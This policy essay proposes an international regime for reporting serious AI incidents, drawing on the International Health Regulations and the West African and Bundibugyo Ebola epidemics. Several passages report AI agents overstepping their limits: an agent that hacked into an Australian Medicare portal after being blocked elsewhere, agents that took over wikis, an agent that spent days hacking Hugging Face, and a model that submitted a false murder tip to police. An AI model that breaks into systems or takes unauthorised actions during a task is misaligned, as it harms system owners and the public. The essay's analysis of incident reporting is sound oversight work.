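# Designing a rapid international response to serious AI incidents, with lessons from Ebola

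## What counts as a serious AI incident, and why Ebola is a useful comparison

A serious AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes severe harm, such as deaths or the irreversible disruption of a power grid. When such an event affects several countries, someone has to notice it, warn others, decide whether it is an emergency, share evidence and approve untried countermeasures. Governments have binding international rules for the early steps when the threat is a disease, but no equivalent for AI. Ebola, a severe and often fatal viral illness, has probably tested those rules harder than any disease except COVID-19. Its two largest epidemics provide most of the evidence here on where such rules work and where they fail.

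AI incidents are hard to respond to partly because of geography. A system running in one country can act on computers in many others within minutes. The company that built the system usually holds the records of what it did, but the authority to act on those records is divided among many governments, most of which have little power over the company.

A 2026 case illustrates this, even though the damage was small. It involved an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the Australian Computer Society's news site, sets out the timeline. On 19 June the agent, which was researching medical spending, failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body and then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had documented the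 breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, but the prime minister called the 83 days between the breach and the first warning "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

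### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Whether that breach was a "serious incident" depends on the definition. The most widely discussed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

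An AI incident is serious if it involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The definitions cover deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, and the phrase "series of events" allows for many small harms that add up to a serious one.

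Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to decide what "serious" means, and legislators have defined it differently. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act with SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models. The European law covers "serious harm to a person's health" but gives no threshold that a developer could measure. The Californian law includes a very high threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below the Californian figures but might well count as serious in Europe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus even on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025. The OECD's explainer, *Name it to tame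 it*, presents its definitions as common reference points for regulators who will keep choosing different scopes. Common reference points seem the realistic aim for an international regime too.

Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards and define them as any events that could have led to an incident. Gomez and colleagues use a narrower definition, a closely averted incident that has revealed a failure mode affecting other systems or jurisdictions. The narrower definition suits international warning better, because another country needs to hear about a near miss only if the same fault could occur there. The Medicare breach fits that definition well. The unauthorised access to a government server arguably makes the breach an incident already, but it is hard to call it a serious one. Other governments needed to know that an OpenAI agent, blocked from one source of data, had broken into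 another, but a rule limited to serious incidents would probably not have obliged anyone to tell them.

Notifications and declarations are easy to confuse. A notification is the first formal warning of an event, sent to an authority or another country before the facts are settled. A declaration is a formal decision that the event is an international emergency. Notifications ought to be easy to send and frequent, even though some will be false alarms. Declarations redirect money and attention and sometimes move markets, so they should be rare and come with reasons. If sending the first warning feels like declaring an emergency, people will put off sending it.

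### The two epidemics and the rules that governed them

The West African epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, according to ECDC's *Ebola outbreak in West Africa 2013-2016 (Zaire virus)*, a summary by the European Union's disease control agency. It spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone and had reached all three countries' capitals by July 2014. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014. Cases also appeared in Italy, Mali, Nigeria, Senegal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to WHO's *Ebola*, the virus had infected more than 28,600 people and killed 11,325 by the time the outbreak formally ended in June 2016. That was more than in all earlier Ebola outbreaks combined.

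The second epidemic, which is still going on, is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire type that struck West Africa. On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) records that a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May and that the health ministry declared an outbreak the same day. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. Uganda, which had imported cases, declared its own outbreak over on 28 July, with 20 confirmed cases and two deaths (Langtree, *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*, 2026). In the Congo the numbers kept climbing. *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), from the vaccine funding coalition CEPI, reports over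 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths across eight provinces by 2 December.

WHO made both declarations under the International Health Regulations (IHR). Its member states adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and amended it in 2024. The IHR require countries to build the capacity to detect outbreaks and to notify WHO of events that might become international emergencies. They also allow the head of WHO to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO then recommends measures, which are not binding.

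WHO's *International Health Regulations* describes the IHR as legally binding on 196 countries, and Palestine became the 197th party in December 2025. Unlike an ordinary treaty, the IHR and their amendments take effect automatically for every state that does not object by a deadline. Eleven countries, including Canada, Germany and the United States, rejected the 2024 amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve first. *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that the US government announced the completion of its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026 and no longer considers itself bound by the IHR. WHO has questioned whether the country can leave with its dues unpaid.

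Two points here matter for AI. The United States, which has stepped away from the International Health Regulations (IHR), is home to many of the largest AI companies. The IHR also place duties only on governments, so a hospital or drug company has to report only what its own government requires.

### Where the comparison holds

Early counts are unreliable in both Ebola outbreaks and AI incidents. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared the emergency on 17 May on the basis of eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Ituri, alongside 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed count, and WHO acted on that inference. Public information about an incident involving OpenAI's agents was similarly incomplete in September 2026. On 7 September, Fortune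 (2026) described how a group of the agents had taken over a German wiki. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced the activity to a dozen more websites. On one of these, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. A rule that required reliable totals before notification would have failed in both cases.

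Spread across borders also comes early. The authorities in Kampala reported Uganda's first two patients within 24 hours of each other, and the two had no apparent link. The expectation that AI incidents will also cross borders early is based more on reasoning than on past disasters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding when people lose control of an AI system, lists the lack of any discussion of international coordination among its main limitations. The reason it gives is that incidents involving distributed copies would almost certainly cross national borders.

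The most instructive similarity between Ebola outbreaks and AI incidents, and the one with the clearest consequences for the rules, is that whoever reports one stands to lose by it. A government that reports Ebola can expect other countries to restrict travel and trade. In its declaration, WHO urged them not to, saying that such measures usually spring from fear, "have no basis in science" and hurt local economies, but WHO can only advise. An AI developer that reports an incident may face legal action. In July 2026 an OpenAI model or agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 August the State Attorneys General (2026) of several US states wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law" and asked it to preserve all relevant documents. It was proper for law officers to send that letter, but it also gave other developers a reason to hesitate before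 volunteering reports of their own incidents.

The German case suggests that companies are tempted not to disclose incidents. According to Fortune, OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. The second point is fair, since a company unsure whether an event counts has an easy reason to wait. OpenAI later filed a report with European regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a partial remedy on paper. It says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness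 in China* (2025) credits with encouraging rapid information sharing. The principle removes one reason not to report, but it does not grant immunity, and a regulator can still follow up the facts in the report.

Responders in both fields also rely on unproven remedies. No approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus existed when WHO declared the emergency, and the first vaccine designed for it entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, more than six months later. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) lists the tools an AI crisis would require: protocols for shutting down models, circuit breakers, and ways of distributing software patches quickly. It calls for more investment in the technology behind such tools. They may not get a real test until they are first used on a large scale.

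### Where it fails, and what that changes

Unlike the Ebola virus, an AI system can act under human direction. Wilkinson and colleagues put malicious use first among the routes to a crisis, and add that attackers could exploit a breakdown with an innocent cause. Publishing details of an outbreak helps people protect themselves, but publishing details of an unpatched fault helps whoever wants to exploit it. An AI regime would therefore need a confidential first stage and an agreed point for informing the public. It would also need a way to proceed without the cooperation of the country where the event began, because that country's government might be behind it. The IHR rely heavily on consulting the affected state, and their definition of a health measure excludes the law enforcement and security measures that an AI regime would have to include.

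Evidence of an epidemic turns up in clinics and public laboratories, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, and that some of it is secret for commercial or security reasons. Even the companies lack some of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues describe cases in which the developer observes the triggering event, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon, but cannot see harm done outside its systems. A duty that binds only governments, as under the IHR, would therefore not cover the developers, who know most. The rules would have to bind developers directly or oblige governments to bind them, and they would have to require developers to preserve records. Victims and outsiders also need a way to report what they know. Researchers traced some of the agents' activity in 2026 through a public statistics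 page at Vanderbilt University, without using OpenAI's files.

It can also be harder to tell when an AI incident is over. Health workers can isolate a patient with Ebola, and Uganda could declare its outbreak over after 42 days without a new local case, although the virus persists in some survivors and can flare up again. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, they can copy the file indefinitely and run it years later, so a quiet period doesn't prove that every copy is gone. Gomez and colleagues therefore treat the theft of weights as grounds for immediate escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm, and they assess irreversibility separately. The decision to end an AI emergency would likewise have to depend on whether defences against the remaining copies are in place.

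AI incidents can also move faster than Ebola outbreaks. WHO asks health workers to monitor the contacts of Ebola patients for 21 days, which gives officials time to meet. Gomez and colleagues note that when users of the chatbot Grok were making sexual deepfakes, the system produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. A committee can't convene that quickly, so whoever runs the system has to take the first containment steps, under authority agreed beforehand and with review afterwards. But speed is easy to overrate. The Medicare breach took about an hour, and nearly all of the 83 days that followed were spent finding it in the logs and deciding to send an email about it. The speed of AI systems doesn't justify giving organisations months to report an incident.

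The last difference, which may be the hardest to legislate for, is that AI has no agreed equivalent of a laboratory test. In May 2026 a laboratory test identified an unknown illness within ten days of the alert. Another test ruled out a supposed case in Kinshasa, and WHO corrected its declaration the same day. Services Australia's staff took five days from the email to confirm that its server had a vulnerability, but establishing what an AI agent did, why it did so and whether it would do it again depends largely on the developer's own records and interpretation. Gomez and colleagues found that when harm builds up over many conversations, it is impossible to tell for any single conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI. They give a level of confidence that AI was a cause, rather than a yes or no. Notification rules could do the same, so that a developer or government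 can send a warning marked "probable". A declaration would need firmer evidence, which means agreeing before the emergency who may examine the developer's systems and what findings other governments will accept as proof.

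## Detecting an incident and notifying other countries

A government bound by the IHR must warn WHO once it concludes that an event might endanger other countries, even if it hasn't identified the disease. The main AI laws mostly set a higher threshold for reporting, and none requires a developer to warn a government outside the law's territory. Under both the health rules and the AI laws, deadlines start only once somebody has noticed that something is wrong, and in the worst cases that took months.

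### From a local report to a warning abroad

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the IHR, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. Each country designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office sends urgent messages to WHO and gathers information from hospitals, border posts and other parts of government. WHO has its own contact points, and governments and WHO confirm their contact details every year.

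When an urgent report reaches the national authorities, they have 48 hours to assess it, using a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. Four diseases skip the assessment: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A single case of any of these goes to WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
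- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Ebola, cholera and yellow fever are among the diseases for which officials must always work through the questions. For an Ebola case, at least two answers will nearly always be yes. Officials can answer the questions without a diagnosis, so several unexplained deaths among nurses at one hospital would require notification because they are both serious and unusual.

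After the first warning, the government keeps sending WHO details such as laboratory results and case numbers as it gets them. A government that knows too little to answer the four questions "should" still keep WHO informed and consult it, where before the 2024 amendments the word was "may". The new wording encourages this without requiring it, and gives officials an acceptable way to raise a concern they can't yet support.

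The regulations also cover cases where a government stays silent. WHO may act on reports from other sources, which in practice include the press and aid organisations. It must ask the country concerned about them, and the country has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. If the country turns down WHO's offer to work together, WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough. Other governments that find evidence of a health risk outside their territory, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad, also have a duty to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

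Warnings to other countries pass through WHO, and at first they are largely confidential. WHO generally doesn't share a government's own notification with other countries until it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or until there is evidence that the country can't contain the event. Confidentiality makes early notification less damaging for the government, but neighbouring countries may hear later than they would like.

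### The months before anyone knew

The first case in the West African outbreak occurred in December 2013. Guinea had never recorded an Ebola outbreak, and local health workers at first suspected cholera. A laboratory identified Ebola in March 2014, and Guinea notified WHO within days. The 24-hour rule could hardly have helped, because for about three months nobody responsible for notifying WHO knew there was anything to report.

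The delay was about the same in 2026, after twelve years and several rounds of reform. WHO's Africa director told reporters that genomic sequencing showed the outbreak began in February, three months before officials declared it in mid-May (Semafor, *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says*, 2026). Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid. Think Global Health (2026) adds that the most widely available tests in the Democratic Republic of the Congo don't reliably detect the Bundibugyo virus, so samples had to travel from Ituri to Kinshasa, through an area of armed conflict and constant migration. Critics also blamed American cuts to foreign health funding. By the time officials announced the outbreak, they had 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as at the equivalent point in West Africa.

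*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four clusters of illness that the open surveillance programme BEACON, run by the authors, picked up in the region in March and April. One was a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu with unresolved laboratory results. Another was a fatal haemorrhagic illness in Kasaï, with secondary cases and a negative Ebola test. In Burundi, 35 people fell ill near the Congolese border and five died, and samples tested negative for more than 200 pathogens. South Sudan had three suspected cases. Investigators followed up on all four clusters, but the first tests were negative or inconclusive, and no public report gives a confirmed cause for any of them.

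Nobody has shown that Bundibugyo virus caused any of these four clusters, and the Burundian samples tested negative for the major viruses of the Ebola family, so the clusters should not be counted as missed chances to catch the epidemic. They do suggest that inquiries tend to end after a negative test. Under Annex 2, the case for telling WHO about a cluster with five deaths gets stronger if 200 tests fail to explain it, because the cluster then looks more unusual than it did before the testing. A warning system needs someone whose job is to keep unexplained reports open.

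WHO received the alert from Ituri on 5 May and waited ten days for confirmatory tests before announcing the outbreak. Some people criticized it for sharing the news too slowly. The criticism has some merit, since the four questions don't require a laboratory result. But those ten days were a small part of the total delay, most of which came before any report reached WHO, when no deadline applied.

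### Uganda and the 7-1-7 targets

Uganda did far better with the same virus in the same month. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) measured its performance against the 7-1-7 targets, which WHO developed with the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives. The targets allow seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day after detection to notify the responsible health authority, and seven days after notification to complete seven early response actions, including laboratory confirmation, infection control and communication with the public. "Notification" here means telling the national authority, so it comes before any message to WHO.

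The earliest infected traveller crossed into Uganda on 8 May. A Congolese man sought care at a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. The health system first recorded the event that day, when a community leader alerted the director general of health services. Detection therefore took six days, and notification took less than one. Responders completed the last of the early actions on 16 May. Only five of Uganda's 20 confirmed cases came from transmission inside the country.

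These figures make the system look slightly better than it was. The review measured time from when the virus entered Uganda, and the same method applied to the Congo would have started the count in February or earlier. The 74 participants were also assessing their own organisations' work, since they came from the health ministry and its partners, and Kayiwa and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given answers that pleased their superiors. Uganda had nearly two decades of practice with related viruses, and its officials had heard informally about suspected cases in Ituri in advance. By contrast, the review identified the formal exchange of surveillance data between the two countries as one of the bottlenecks.

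Even so, the method is more useful than a single deadline because it shows which stage was slow. Kayiwa and colleagues cite an assessment of 41 health events in five countries, in which 71% met the one-day target for notification but only 54% met the seven-day target for detection. Once people detected an event, they usually reported it on time. If the same is true of AI, a law that sets only a reporting deadline addresses the easier of the two steps.

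### What AI laws require in December 2026

Three laws set the main reporting duties for developers of the most capable AI models. One of them has not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
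| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The European Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. This regime is the closest of the three to the spirit of the IHR.

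The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Reports go to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened, and they inform the European Commission. The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 or later.

In California, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and employees who assess these risks have legal protection if they blow the whistle (CalMatters, 2025). It isn't always clear who has to report, because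 the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that went into a model, and many companies don't publish that figure. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

New York's law has the shortest general deadline of the three, at 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it brought some key definitions into line with California's. The 72 hours start when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, so a company that took three weeks to decide could still report on time.

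None of these laws requires notice to a foreign government. California's allows state officials to pass reports on to the federal government, but doesn't mention other countries. Under New York's, reports go to a state financial regulator. The European rules provide for sharing information across borders, but only among the Union's own members and institutions. A developer could comply with all three without informing the country where the harm occurred.

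In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a faster rule for the United States. Developers would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim in it might be that the model can't help someone without cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakened such a claim would be an incident, even if no one was harmed. Ortega takes this approach from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where American rules also count near misses as incidents.

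The definition saves regulators from having to foresee every kind of accident. But the developer would write the claims and later judge events against them, and vague claims are hard to weaken. An agency would need to review the wording before release. Otherwise, developers who worded their claims most cautiously would have the fewest events counted as incidents. The proposal also covers only the domestic response. The agency could order containment and investigate the cause, but the scheme would not require it to tell other countries.

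### The Medicare breach against the clock

Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament record the Medicare breach with unusual precision, so we can test these deadlines against it. The table lists the events in ACS's timeline and when notice would have been due under each deadline, had it applied and started on 12 August, though OpenAI may have known of the breach earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event or deadline |
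|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has documented the breach internally |
| 13 August | 55 | *Notice due under a 24-hour rule, as Ortega proposes* |
| 15 August | 57 | *Notice due under a 72-hour rule, as in New York* |
| 17 August | 59 | *Notice due under a five-day rule, as in the EU Code for serious cybersecurity breaches* |
| 27 August | 69 | *Notice due under a 15-day rule, as in California* |
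| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office has been told |

OpenAI's email came two weeks after the longest of these deadlines would have passed, but it probably broke none of them. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and the breach caused no injury. New York's law wasn't in force. The European Code might have covered the cyberattack if it was serious enough, but the report would have gone to Brussels. Ortega's scheme applies to publicly released systems, and this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, within 12 hours in the worst cases,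 but that duty falls on the organisation under attack, which didn't know about the breach.

Detection took up to 54 days and notification at least 29, against 7-1-7 targets of seven days and one day. The faster rules would have removed most of the 29 days, but none of them would have shortened the time before OpenAI's retrospective review found the breach. The company also failed to see what its own agent was doing in another incident. People familiar with the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in said that the agent spent days hacking. OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Detection needs its own standard, perhaps a limit on the time between an agent's run and a check of its logs if the agent has internet access. Seven days, as in the 7-1-7 targets, would be a natural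 limit, though nobody has tested whether it is feasible for billions of runs.

The last nine days were due to the Australian government's own handling. OpenAI had emailed a tip-off inbox that staff checked only once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, had read parts of its program files and had created a small test file. It looked like a vulnerability report, and the cybersecurity team treated it as one. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have seen its wider significance at once, learned of it no earlier than the prime minister's office.

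The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* judged the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not built to recognise a novel event like this one. Officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so for days nobody considered what it meant beyond the one server. An equivalent of the IHR focal point would have addressed many of these problems. It would need a known address with staff on duty at all hours, and a standard label for reports that an AI system acted on its own.

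Australia has responded by moving towards its own law. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the government accepted all of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, but this created no duty to report and set no starting date. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that on the same day the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised mandatory safeguards, breach reporting and a new regulator. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

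If enough countries did the same, developers would have to notify governments almost everywhere, even without a treaty. That could be the quickest route to international notification, and it would bind companies directly. But it favours countries whose markets developers can't do without. A small state with few paying customers would struggle to enforce such a law against a company on another continent, and would still depend on someone else to pass on the warning.

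Countries could fill that gap by adapting the IHR's rule on health risks that a government identifies outside its own territory. Once authorities in a developer's home country learned that its system had caused harm abroad, they would have 24 hours to tell the affected country. For the Medicare breach, such a rule would have worked only if OpenAI had also been required to tell an American authority.

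### A false tip in Philadelphia

In a smaller case from the same summer, the victim had the evidence but couldn't recognise it. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, almost the same interval as in Australia, whereas the first two of the 7-1-7 targets would together allow eight days.

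The police received the tip immediately, but it ended up marked as spam. They could not have known from the form that a language model had written it, or that the same company's tests might be sending forms to other public bodies. Only the developer could connect the tip to a separate case that Anthropic disclosed in the same report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

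No AI law in force would have required Anthropic to report the tip, which injured nobody and fell far below the damage thresholds in the American laws. A police department would still want to hear about it quickly, because a false lead in a murder inquiry can waste detectives' time and distress a family. This kind of event seems to call for a duty to tell the owner of the affected system, whatever the size of the harm, though notice to governments can be more selective.

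### How much to report

The best evidence for a low threshold comes from Uganda. The early warning from Ituri was about suspected cases, and it was useful because nobody waited to confirm them. Low thresholds do generate false alarms. By 8 July, Uganda had tested more than 2,337 people for viral haemorrhagic fevers and confirmed 20 cases of Bundibugyo disease, which is over a hundred tests for every case. Few people would call that a waste, given how the same virus spread in the Congo. An unnecessary test and some worry do less harm than a missed case, which can start a chain of infections.

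AI incidents may not have such a favourable ratio. In a large batch of runs, an agent might try a password it shouldn't have, or submit a form it was told to leave alone, thousands of times. If each attempt went to several governments as a separate warning, the serious warnings would be hard to find. The Medicare email sat unread for a day and a half even without that many warnings in the inbox. BEACON's unexplained clusters suggest the same limit, since four signals were evidently already more than the region's investigators could follow to a conclusion.

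Duplicate reports add work for developers. When Australia was preparing its cyber security legislation, companies and other bodies complained of a growing reporting burden and of having to report the same event more than once, according to Parliament of Australia's *Evidence to the Committee*. The complaint is reasonable, because a developer facing an incident in ten countries could spend its first day filling in forms instead of containing the system. The American laws partly address this. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's regulator can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, and California has a similar provision. An international regime could let one short notice satisfy every participating country.

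Developers could also group repeated events with the same cause into a single notice and update it as the count rises, much as health ministries report an outbreak rather than each patient. This would keep the reporting threshold low without adding a notice for every event. Grouping depends on the developer correctly judging that the events share a cause, so the developer should send the notice before finishing that analysis.

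Overload is manageable, mostly through staffing and format. The travel bans, lawsuits and public anger that can follow an honest report are harder to manage. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that he was disappointed. The criticism was fair, since OpenAI had known about the breach for at least four weeks. But OpenAI had found it by searching its old records, and a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided the criticism.

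Laws that start the reporting deadline at discovery give companies less reason to look for incidents, because a company can't be late in reporting an incident it hasn't discovered. New York's penalties apply to failures to report and to false statements, but not to poor monitoring as such. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts these penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The remedy would be to require developers to search their records on a schedule, and to treat a missed search as a violation in its own right. Companies would then face less legal risk if they looked and reported promptly than if they didn't look.

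Confidentiality also helps, as long as the people whose systems are at risk still get an early warning. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California exempts incident reports from its public records laws and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Confidentiality protects a developer from headlines while the facts are uncertain, but the owner of a compromised server in Canberra needs to be told within hours and has no other way to find out.

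## How health emergencies have been declared since 2014

After a government notifies WHO of an outbreak, WHO has to decide whether it is an international emergency. In 2014 that decision came 139 days after Guinea announced that it had Ebola. In 2026 it came two days after the Congolese announcement. The legal test was the same both times, so most of the difference must come from how people applied it.

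### The legal test and who applies it

The International Health Regulations (IHR) define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and "potentially" requires a coordinated international response, according to the text quoted in International Business Times' *Ebola Outbreak 2014* (2014). The definition sets no numerical thresholds, and the word "potentially" means that an event can qualify without anyone showing that the affected country has already lost control.

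The director-general, the head of WHO, decides whether to declare an emergency. Article 12 sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces its current wording. A director-general who thinks an emergency is under way first consults the governments of the countries where it is happening. If they agree, the director-general asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what temporary recommendations to issue. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency at all. The director-general then makes the final decision, so an affected government can delay a declaration but can't veto it.

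Read literally, Article 12 doesn't require the committee to meet before the director-general declares an emergency, provided the affected governments accept the declaration. But the article also lists the committee's advice among the things the director-general must consider, so the point can be argued either way. Until 2026, every WHO director-general avoided the question by convening the committee first.

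A declaration has fairly modest legal effects. The director-general must issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. WHO may share with all countries information that a government gave it in confidence. Since the 2024 amendments took effect, WHO must also work to remove barriers to medicines, vaccines and other health products. For example, if a country asks for a manufacturer's technical file, WHO must provide it within 30 days, as long as the manufacturer has consented. Other countries agree to help only as far as their laws and resources allow, so no government has to provide a particular sum of money or number of doctors.

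### From March to August 2014

Guinea's health ministry announced on 22 March 2014 that the illness in its forest region was Ebola. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2014) published the report a day later, with 49 cases and 29 deaths. WHO staff were more worried than that short notice suggests. A memo to the organisation's Africa director on 25 March pointed out that the virus was new to Guinea, health workers were dying, and there were reports of infections from Liberia and Sierra Leone. Cheng and Satter (2015) described the memo and other internal documents in *Emails*, for the Associated Press.

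On 31 March, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that had worked on Ebola outbreaks in nine countries, publicly called the outbreak "unprecedented" because the cases were so widely scattered. WHO's chief spokesman disputed the word the next day, according to MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015). He also asked on Twitter whether people wanted to disrupt a whole region's economy over 130 suspected and confirmed cases. In mid-April an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office wrote to headquarters in Geneva under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". He said that "what we see is the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders.

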